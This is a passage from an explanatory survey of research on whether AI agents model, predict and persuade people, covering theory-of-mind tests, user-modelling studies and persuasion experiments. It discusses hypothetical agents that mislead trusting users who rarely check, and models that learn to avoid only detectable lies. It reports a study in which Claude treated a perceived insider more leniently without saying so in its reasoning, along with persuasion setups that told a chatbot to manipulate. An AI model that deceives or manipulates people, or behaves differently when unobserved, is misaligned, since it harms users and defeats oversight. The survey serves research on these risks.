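An agent with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.5 achieves every goal with up to 101 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible agent would. If a landlady has a 50% chance of answering a reminder, the agent's estimate of that chance will be between 40% and 60%. If she has a 1% chance of bursting into tears, the error can be as large as two percentage points, so the agent's estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 3%. Competent agents can therefore be ignorant of rare reactions, which is not very reassuring because a rare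 reaction may be the one that matters most.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that are only good at getting immediate results. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can extract such a model from these agents, because they need not contain one. A chatbot that had learned only to give the most pleasing reply to each message could be very good at pleasing people without any recoverable estimate of how they would react. So an agent doesn't always have to predict people to influence them. The companion app that learned to talk about sitting alone in the dark may be an example.

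The theorem also fits human beings poorly because it assumes that the agent can see everything that matters and that the probabilities never change. An agent writing to the landlady cannot see her mood, and her patience may run out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can see only in part, and shows that even less general agents contain enough information to build a model from. This brings the mathematics closer to covering dealings with people, but it is still a long way off.

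The theorem concerns whatever environment the agent is good at, so an agent that is good at Go has a model of Go. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. But if an agent has to deal with people's responses, and its goals take many steps, it needs a model of those responses. Richens and colleagues add that where learning such a model is infeasible, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. If people are too unpredictable to model, agents will be bad at working with them.

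Researchers disagree about whether training an agent to reach goals is enough to produce this kind of model. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities could all come from maximising reward. On this view, an agent among other agents will become socially intelligent because it can get more reward by anticipating and influencing them. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) replied that maximising reward doesn't explain social intelligence or several of the other abilities, and compared the idea to the economist's picture of people as only pursuing gain.

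In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), each artificial agent learned to model the others with a neural network, and earned extra reward when its actions changed what they did. This shows that a program can learn to influence others by modelling them. It is weaker evidence for Silver and colleagues' view, because the researchers rewarded influence directly rather than waiting for it to appear by itself.

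### From predicting people to steering them

An agent that can predict people's responses can steer them only if their responses depend on what it does. A weather forecaster can predict rain but can't cause or prevent it. If the landlady has decided to keep the deposit whatever anyone writes to her, an agent that understood her perfectly would know that no email would change her mind. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related objection to Bostrom, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom compares the relation between a supercomputer and a human to that between a human and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are much cleverer than mice but can't get mice to do what they want.

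To steer people, an agent also has to predict how they would respond to different things it could say. A company could know that people who write after midnight usually come back without knowing how to bring back someone who wouldn't otherwise have come.

The blog post *levels of superpersuasion* argues that such predictions might not help an AI persuade people much. Much human persuasion is an exchange, in which people do what someone wants because they get something in return. An employer can offer a salary, a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, and a stranger in a bar can offer a romantic fling. Intelligence alone doesn't provide any of these. If most persuasion is exchange, an AI that can only talk will be at a serious disadvantage.

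This is a good objection to the idea that a clever enough system could talk anyone into anything, and researchers still disagree about whether persuasion has a limit. It is weaker against agents, because people give them things to trade. An agent with a company's budget can offer a salary or a discount as easily as a manager can. The example of the fling also looks less convincing, because Vera, who fell in love with her customised version of Claude, evidently got something she valued from it. Affection may be one of the few things a chatbot can offer without money, although her case doesn't show that anyone could get her to do something in exchange for it.

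Everyday tasks require only a little steering. If an agent's wording raises the chance from 40% to 50% that a landlady returns a deposit, it has influenced one landlady in ten. That is a modest effect, but a company with a million such agents, each seeking one deposit, would get 100,000 more deposits back.

### What keeps an agent honest

The expected value of a message depends only on the responses to it, not on whether it is honest. In this sense, nothing in the process favours honesty unless someone adds it. But there are usually several added reasons to be honest, and some of them come from the agent's circumstances.

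One is the chance of getting caught. Carlsmith mentions an AI that could lie but knows it would be found out, and that this would damage its objectives. In the example of the climbing weekend, the chance of getting caught was enough to keep the agent honest with careful users. It did little to keep the agent honest with trusting users, who had only a 0.02 chance of finding out. The agent's loss from being exposed would have to rise from 20 to more than 150 before telling them everything became the better option.

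An inhibition against misleading people, by contrast, applies whether or not anyone finds out. If the agent counted every misleading message as a loss of 3, a selective message to the trusting users would be worth 4.6, and the agent would tell them everything instead. A small dislike of misleading people therefore protects the people most at risk better than a large fear of getting caught.

Developers may try to train a system to dislike lying and instead train it to fear getting caught. Carlsmith warns that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that would be detected, since those are the only ones anyone can penalise. The two look the same during testing, but the difference appears when the agent deals with someone who doesn't check what it says.

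He recommends shaping both an agent's options (what it can do and what happens if it tries) and its motivations (what it cares about). His example is an employee who thinks about hacking into her company's payment system. Companies secure their payment systems, and most employees also think stealing is wrong, so the company doesn't depend entirely on its security or on its employees' honesty. For the agent that writes to landladies, someone could check a sample of its emails against the facts, and its developers could also train it to care about telling the truth.

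Language models learn from human writing, in which people value honesty but also lie a great deal. Post-training then pushes them towards honesty or away from it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that influencing what others believe is one of the primary functions of language, and that developers have more recently trained models deliberately to produce particular psychological reactions. Rewarding replies that users like may not make a model more honest.

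### Being able to manipulate and being inclined to

Not everyone who understands other people well uses that understanding to deceive them. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* states that successful lying requires theory of mind, and cites experiments in which children who were better at lying also did better on stories that tested theory of mind. But it also reports that, regardless of the consequences, some people tell the truth and others lie.

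Studies of whether children with better theory of mind lie more often have had mixed results. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Children who understood that other people may want different things, or may not know what the child knows, developed further as liars. Understanding that others can have false beliefs did not predict this, which is odd because liars try to create false beliefs. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game, but also cites a growing body of research that links theory of mind to more frequent and more skillful lying.

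Children also lie to help others. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 109 children aged three to five play a version of hide-and-seek in which they could lie to help someone else win a benefit. Older children told more of these lies, and the lies were related to understanding false beliefs. These findings can't be used to predict how an AI system will behave, because children have parents, friends and consciences, but they do show that a person's ability to deceive others doesn't determine whether they will do it or for whose benefit.

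An agent also needs to understand people to avoid misleading them. Suppose a chatbot tells the man that the club offers free climbing on Fridays. To climbers, "free climbing" means climbing without pulling on the equipment, and the session costs £12. The sentence is true, but a chatbot that can't predict how a beginner would read it will leave him thinking the session costs nothing. If it could predict the misunderstanding, it could prevent it, but it could also exploit it to fill the class. Making agents worse at predicting people would therefore make them less useful and, in cases like this, more likely to mislead.

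### Which version of the argument survives

An agent can be capable without being able to understand and steer people, so the strongest version of the argument is false. A system can play Go better than anyone alive, or prove theorems, without any model of a human being. Carlsmith likewise argues that a future AI highly skilled at some kind of scientific research, but not at persuasion or hacking, might be about as useful for curing cancer as one that also had those skills, and much less dangerous.

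The argument holds up much better when it is limited to agents that work among people. An agent that has to recover deposits, negotiate contracts or manage staff, over many steps and with many different people, must be able to predict how they will respond. It can then steer them to the extent that their responses depend on what it says and does. How well it has to understand them depends on the job. An agent that manages a team for a year has to know who is about to resign, but one that books restaurant tables needs to know little more than that the staff will ask for a name and a time.

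A weaker version of the argument is that capable agents are likely to have this ability, including some whose work doesn't require it. Developers tend to train one general model and adapt it to many tasks, because that is often cheaper than building a separate system for each. Carlsmith observes that training a system on huge collections of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its situation. The same text is full of people flattering, threatening and consoling one another, so an agent used only for mathematics may still have learned a great deal about people.

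None of these versions of the argument supports the conclusion that agents will manipulate people by default. Whether they do depends on what their developers reward, whether anyone checks, and whether the agents object to lying even when nobody will find out. For example, an agent that recovers rental deposits has to know which emails landlords answer, but it doesn't have to invent a tenant's sick mother to get a reply.

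## How well current models read and predict people

An agent that recovers deposits from landlords has to predict how they will respond, and researchers test this kind of prediction in several ways. Most tests use made-up characters, so that the researchers know exactly what each character has seen and what the right answer is. Other studies examine what models can infer about real people, including the user.

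### The false-belief test

Psychologists devised the best-known test in the 1980s, for children. In one version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

Sally doesn't know the marble is in the box, so she will look in the basket. To predict this, a child has to keep what Sally believes separate from what is true. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, a child could pass just by saying where it was. Children generally begin to pass between ages four and six.

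In work first released in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models tests like this. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. Kosinski argued that the ability emerged from learning to predict text, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) recounts.

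Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied to the early claims by making small changes to the stories. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes there is chocolate inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it held chocolate. Ullman concluded that the models probably weren't using theory of mind.

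Other researchers then used software to search for stories that models would get wrong, with characters coming and going, talking and moving things around. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that on these stories GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and that of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, fell to zero. The scores are low partly because the software looked for stories that models fail. Adults sometimes fail altered stories too, though few would get the one with the transparent bag wrong.

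### Whether newer models withstand altered stories

Since then, developers have introduced reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All of them got full marks on the Sally-Anne test. They did almost as well on a harder version that asks what one character thinks another believes, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks.

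Ullman's altered stories may be in newer models' training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new ones, two for each of seven kinds of change. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on it and then reads the label. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory of putting toys in it. When asked why, it changed its answer.

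Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off, excluding two kinds of change that nearly every model failed. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, rather than giving them a new ability. That is a reasonable explanation of the shoe box example, since Claude could answer correctly once someone prompted it to think again.

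The changes that made the models fail put an object in plain view, either by making its container transparent or by placing it on top of something instead of inside. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, but he would probably see the flower on the suitcase as he came in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people get this right by picturing the room. The test is small, and one could reasonably object that Adu might glance at the chest first. Still, Claude recognised a familiar type of story and missed the detail that made this one different.

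Models also have trouble predicting what people will believe when they get partial evidence. *MuSeToM* (2026), a set of 2,415 human-checked items, tests whether models can judge when something a character perceives should change what the character believes. Leading models tended to infer too readily that the character's beliefs had changed, and to confuse noticeable evidence with sufficient evidence. For example, if Sally heard a thud from the next room, a model with this bias might conclude that she now knows the marble is in the box. An agent with this bias would overestimate how easily a hint could change someone's mind.

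### From knowing what someone believes to acting on it

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes explicit theory of mind, which is recognising what someone believes, from applied theory of mind, which includes using that belief to predict what they will do. On one set of stories, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time.

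Each question had two possible answers, so the model did worse than random guessing. Presumably it kept predicting what the characters would do if they knew what the reader knew. In the same way, a chatbot might correctly say that a landlady hasn't seen the inspection report, then predict her reply as if she had read it. When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its accuracy rose to 63.2%. The model evidently had much of the information it needed but didn't use it unprompted. The study covered only three fairly small models, so it is a poor guide to the best ones.

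A game devised at Google tests a wider range. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave pairs of AI players a profession each and a list of four words, and told them to pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one player is a nurse, the other is a climber, and the words are "syringe", "rope", "bandage" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If each knows the other's job, both should pick "bandage", which has something to do with both.
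- If the nurse knows the other player is a climber, but the climber knows nothing about the nurse, both should pick "rope".
- If neither knows the other's job, both should pick "house", since it is a common word that favours neither.

Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word in nearly every game in which at least one player knew the other's job. Most of the other 13 models, which were generally much smaller, did so in only 20–30% of games when just one player knew the other's job. Often the player who knew more didn't account for how little the other knew. When neither player knew anything about the other, even Gemini struggled unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. The usual mistake was to pick the word that suited the player's own job, as a nurse might by expecting a stranger to think of syringes.

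In the test closest to manipulation, models have to make someone believe something. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave six models and 40 people goals such as making a character named Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. They could only move objects and send characters from room to room. One solution is to send Liam into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out, and then move the machine to the lobby. Harder tasks combined several goals or involved what one character believes about another's beliefs.

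For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about, and asked the models questions about it. Their counts for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs work out as follows:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about every belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
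| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The human participants did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Sonnet 4.5 could have been due to chance. Three of the models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at creating them, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. GPT-5 completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those where it had got a question wrong, so a developer who quizzed it would have learned very little about whether it could mislead people.

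People and models both found true beliefs easier to bring about than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider good news. It is only mildly good news, because the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the best of the models. The task was far simpler than deceiving someone in real life, since Liam goes wherever he is told and never questions why. On the other hand, all six models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

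### Whether pattern-matching is good enough

Models' training data includes many false-belief stories and the papers about them, so models may pass the tests by recognising the form of the story and filling in the usual answer, without working out what anyone believes. Claude's mistake about the flower is what we would expect if it were doing this.

Sahin and colleagues tested the objection by looking inside a model, Qwen2.5-14B. They compared false-belief stories with two other kinds of problem. In one, someone takes a photograph and then the scene changes, so the photograph is out of date. In the other, a program either makes a separate copy of a list or gives the list a second name, then changes the original. A separate copy keeps the old values, much as Sally keeps her old belief.

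Mostly the same components of the model detected the mismatch in the belief stories, the photograph problems and the code problems. The researchers also took the internal signal for "out of date" from the photograph problems and added it while the model read about a character who had seen everything. This pushed the model towards the outdated answer slightly more strongly than the signal from the belief stories did. The signal from the code problems had about three-quarters of the effect.

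This makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised stories about marbles, since a list in a computer program looks nothing like such a story. It also suggests that the model has no special faculty for thinking about minds, or at least relies heavily on a more general one. It processes Sally's belief much as it would an old photograph. Human brains, by contrast, seem to have regions that respond more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

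Many failures may also come from models losing track of what happened in a story. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had models translate stories into a formal list of events, which an ordinary program then used to track where everything was and who had seen or heard what. On one test about household activities, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 69% to 91%. People score about 83%. Without this help, the models were much worse at questions about what a character wanted than at questions about what the character believed. Sonnet 4.5 answered 52% of the questions about wants correctly and 93% of those about beliefs. With the help, its score on wants rose to 89%, and its score on beliefs stayed at 93%.

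The usual reply to the pattern-matching objection is correct that the argument about agents requires only successful prediction. If an agent correctly predicts that a landlady will pay after hearing a story about a sick mother, it makes no difference to her whether the agent understood her compassion or had read a thousand similar emails. The reply also fits Yi and colleagues' results, since an agent can use ordinary software to make up for its poor record-keeping without becoming more insightful.

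The objection still matters, because a system that relies on familiar patterns will make mistakes when a situation only looks familiar. How much this limits an agent depends on its work. Most disputes about deposits are alike, so an agent that handles thousands of them can still do its job if it gets the unusual ones wrong, but a similar mistake could ruin a single delicate negotiation. The tests with marbles and coffee machines are also a poor measure of how well models understand feelings, because working out that a man is lonely and too proud to admit it takes more than keeping track of what he has seen.

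### What models can tell about the person typing

Real users give away a lot about themselves. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal details such as age, income and location from ordinary text people had written. The man who asked for a curry for one had already told the chatbot that he lived alone, and if he mentioned the price of the vegetables or the name of a bus route, it might be able to narrow down where he lived.

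*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested whether a model could infer 21 attributes of a user, including social and medical ones, from a single chatbot conversation. In the most extreme case, the model got 15 right without anyone having to trick the user into revealing anything. Most conversations revealed less, but *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that what regular users reveal can add up across conversations. It also cites research in which models inferred users' personality traits from their chats.

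These studies asked models to make the inferences. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot makes them without being asked and relies on them when it replies. Researchers investigate this by training a simple program, called a probe, to predict something about the user from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy.

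*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) identifies a serious problem with this evidence. A simple program that counted words and short phrases, without looking inside the model, identified the users' attributes with 92–98% accuracy. The conversations were role-played, and their writers deliberately made the attributes obvious. If a user mentions her grandchildren and her pension, her age can be inferred from almost any record of the text. The high scores therefore don't show whether the model had inferred the users' attributes.

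Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, because they changed the user model and observed the effects. They used three small open models and about 58,000 conversations, nearly half of them real chats. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, emotional state and trust in AI. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers. Using these numbers, a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation had to give the same answers.

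The researchers could change the model's estimate of the user by editing these numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit such as changing "male" to "female" succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size, though other attributes also changed 37% of the time. The edits also changed the model's responses. In one example, lowering the user's supposed income made its travel suggestions cheaper. Making the user seem well-intentioned reduced its refusal rate for the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

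Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on users who openly announced their attributes were nearly perfect on similar users, but scored only about 0.4 out of 1 on natural conversations. This supports Garg's doubts about role-play. The study doesn't show whether the models are right about their users, because the researchers compared each model's representation of the user only with its own answers, not with the actual user. On average, the models represented users as European men with middle incomes and no interest in politics, though they weren't very confident.

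A larger model's picture of its user can be badly wrong and still control what it does. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated the model's activations into text and found signs that it was fixated on the idea that the user wasn't a native English speaker. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. It still did so when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They traced the problem to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with replies in the original language. Because their method sometimes invents details, they also checked this finding in other ways.

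Models can also recognise particular people. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, email addresses and professions of various users. Claude could recall specific achievements of 61–71% of the famous ones. It also treated some users differently, though most of the differences were small. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was about seven percentage points less likely to be suspicious of a borderline request than with ordinary users. Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in fewer than 1% of trials, so someone who read the reasoning would usually have missed the effect. An agent that misled trusting users but not careful ones might be equally hard to catch.

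### Predicting what a particular person will say or do

The most direct test of whether a model can predict people is to have it answer questions as a particular person would and compare its answers with the person's own. Researchers call such a simulation a digital twin.

In the best-known study, J. S. Park and colleagues interviewed real people, built simulations of them from the interviews, and had the simulations answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. People often change their answers when asked the same questions two weeks later, so the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers and her simulation gets 68 right, its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the simulations scored 0.83 using the interviews alone and 0.86 when they also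 had survey answers.

Most of this accuracy came from knowing what kind of person was being simulated, not from detailed knowledge of the individual. Simulations that knew only people's demographic details, such as their age and sex, scored 0.74, and the interview added 0.09. The simulations did worse on economic games, in which people make choices about money instead of giving opinions, scoring only 0.66.

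A later data set, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans who answered hundreds of questions about their personalities, abilities and preferences. Simulations based on it got about 72% of the answers right, or 88% after allowing for people's inconsistency. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the same data to test GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on 600 predictions. The model got about 57% exactly right when given a person's full set of earlier answers and about 62% when given a profile of the answers that mattered for each kind of prediction, so more information doesn't always lead to better predictions.

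Such averages can make a model look more perceptive than it is. Suppose most people rate their own sociability at 3 or 4 out of 5. A model that guesses 3.5 for everyone will be nearly right about most of them and badly wrong about anyone who answers 1. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models predict personality from a person's writing, their answers often stay close to what is typical of people in general, or to the models' own assumptions about people. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes a similar point about surveys. A model can match the average answers of a population without getting individuals right.

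Models are therefore worst at predicting the people who differ most from others like them, and better at predicting what people say than what they do with money. Survey answers also don't show how someone would react to one message rather than another, which an agent must predict to steer them. A digital twin of a landlady might correctly report that she thinks tenants deserve fair treatment, yet fail to predict whether a friendly reminder or a formal letter would get the deposit back.

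An agent that writes to a million landlords to recover deposits doesn't need much information about each one. If friendly reminders work better on average, which it can learn by counting replies, it will recover more by sending them to everyone. A companion app that tries to keep one lonely man talking needs more information about him in particular, because what appeals to most people may not appeal to him. But it also has months of his conversation to learn from, and it can check its predictions about him every evening.

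## How far talking with an AI changes beliefs and actions

A companion app that adjusts its messages every evening to keep a lonely man talking is in effect running a poor experiment on him. If he stays an hour longer after a sad message, the message may have kept him there, or he may have stayed in because of rain. To find out how far a chatbot influences people, researchers need experiments that separate its effect from other causes.

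### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a tax on sugary drinks. They ask 1,000 people how much they agree with the tax, from 0 to 100, and the average answer is 50. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for the tax. The other, the control group, talks to a chatbot about gardening. Afterwards everyone answers the question again, and the first group averages 62 while the control group averages 52.

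The chatbot group moved 12 percentage points, but the control group moved 2 without any persuasion, so the chatbot's effect is 10 points. Because people were assigned at random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance. If people had chosen their own group, those already warming to the tax might have picked the conversation about it. The effect is an average, so everyone may have moved 10 points, or one person in five may have moved 50 while the rest didn't move.

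Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments like this with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

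A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. That is still a lot for a nine-minute conversation on a topic such as rail fares.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the chatbots separately, so they could estimate how much each one contributed:

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in percentage points |
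|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Choosing among draft replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models.

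Surprisingly, no form of personalisation added as much as one point. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party.

Providing facts had a much larger effect. The researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions, and the most effective told it to provide plenty of information. Two methods that focus more on the listener, drawing out their views before arguing and appealing to their moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

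The methods that made the AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

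The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. In one test, the researchers told a model to make information up, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Errors are probably a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. If so, an honest chatbot isn't necessarily less persuasive, and a chatbot can misinform thousands of people without anyone telling it to lie.

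Researchers disagree about which kind of training makes models most persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that training on persuasive examples did make a model more persuasive. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Some texts came from a small model that the researchers had trained on conspiracy theories, and others from the same model after further training on persuasive arguments.

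The further training increased the model's effect by a Cohen's *d* of 0.30. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the changes in opinion follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.30 means that the average reader of the better-trained model had a larger change in opinion than about 62% of the other model's readers.

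Dalmiere and colleagues then added preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments to favour the more persuasive one. This made no detectable difference (*d* = 0.03), but the result is weak evidence that preference optimisation never helps. The pairs came from the same collection as the earlier examples, so they may have added little to the model's training. The researchers also hadn't registered their plans in advance, and the effects of training depended on readers' initial views.

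### Chatbots against human persuaders

An effect of ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same time. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human persuaders using an online quiz that rewarded people for doing well. While they answered, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person with an incentive to succeed tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders both when it argued for right answers, which raised people's scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them.

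Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. So a chatbot's influence may not grow the more people talk to it.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz study, and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular chatbot is. Of the 12 comparisons, seven used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the review leaves out later ones.

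Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly skilled people. Ordinary participants moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after about eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

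The AI's great advantage was how much it could write and how quickly. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. This may also help explain the review's result, since a chatbot that writes one short message can't use its speed.

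Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested instead that Claude succeeded because it expressed more conviction than people did. The later experiments don't support this as a general explanation. The AI models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though they also hedged less, and adjusting for such differences in language didn't reduce the models' lead.

Participants were poor at spotting false claims. They were about equally likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up whether many or few of its claims were false. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

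### From opinions to actions

People may tell a researcher that they now support a cause and then do nothing about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The two experiments included 14,779 UK adults and eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

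In the first experiment, chatbots' effects on opinions were almost unrelated to their effects on signatures (a correlation of 0.05). Instructing the chatbot to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model use any mix of the techniques, raised it by 23.7 points.

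The two effects also came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. For example, a woman who has opposed factory farming for years is already convinced, but she may not sign a petition until someone suggests it.

Donations followed a similar pattern, except that concrete facts about what a donation achieves did seem to help. In the last of the experiments against human experts, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6p per person. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, increased them by 21.3p.

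### Telling a chatbot to manipulate

These experiments measured persuasion of any kind. To find out whether manipulation in particular makes a chatbot more effective, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro, and the studies covered three subjects:

- **Public policy.** Participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places.
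- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one.
- **Health.** They chose between two food supplements, one of which was more effective but had worse or less certain side effects.

About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini, which had instructions to argue for one option without revealing this goal. For half of these participants, it also had instructions to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For the other half, it had instructions not to deceive people or invent information.

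Participants could then act on their choice, for example by donating part of their bonus, investing it, or giving it up for a trial of the supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

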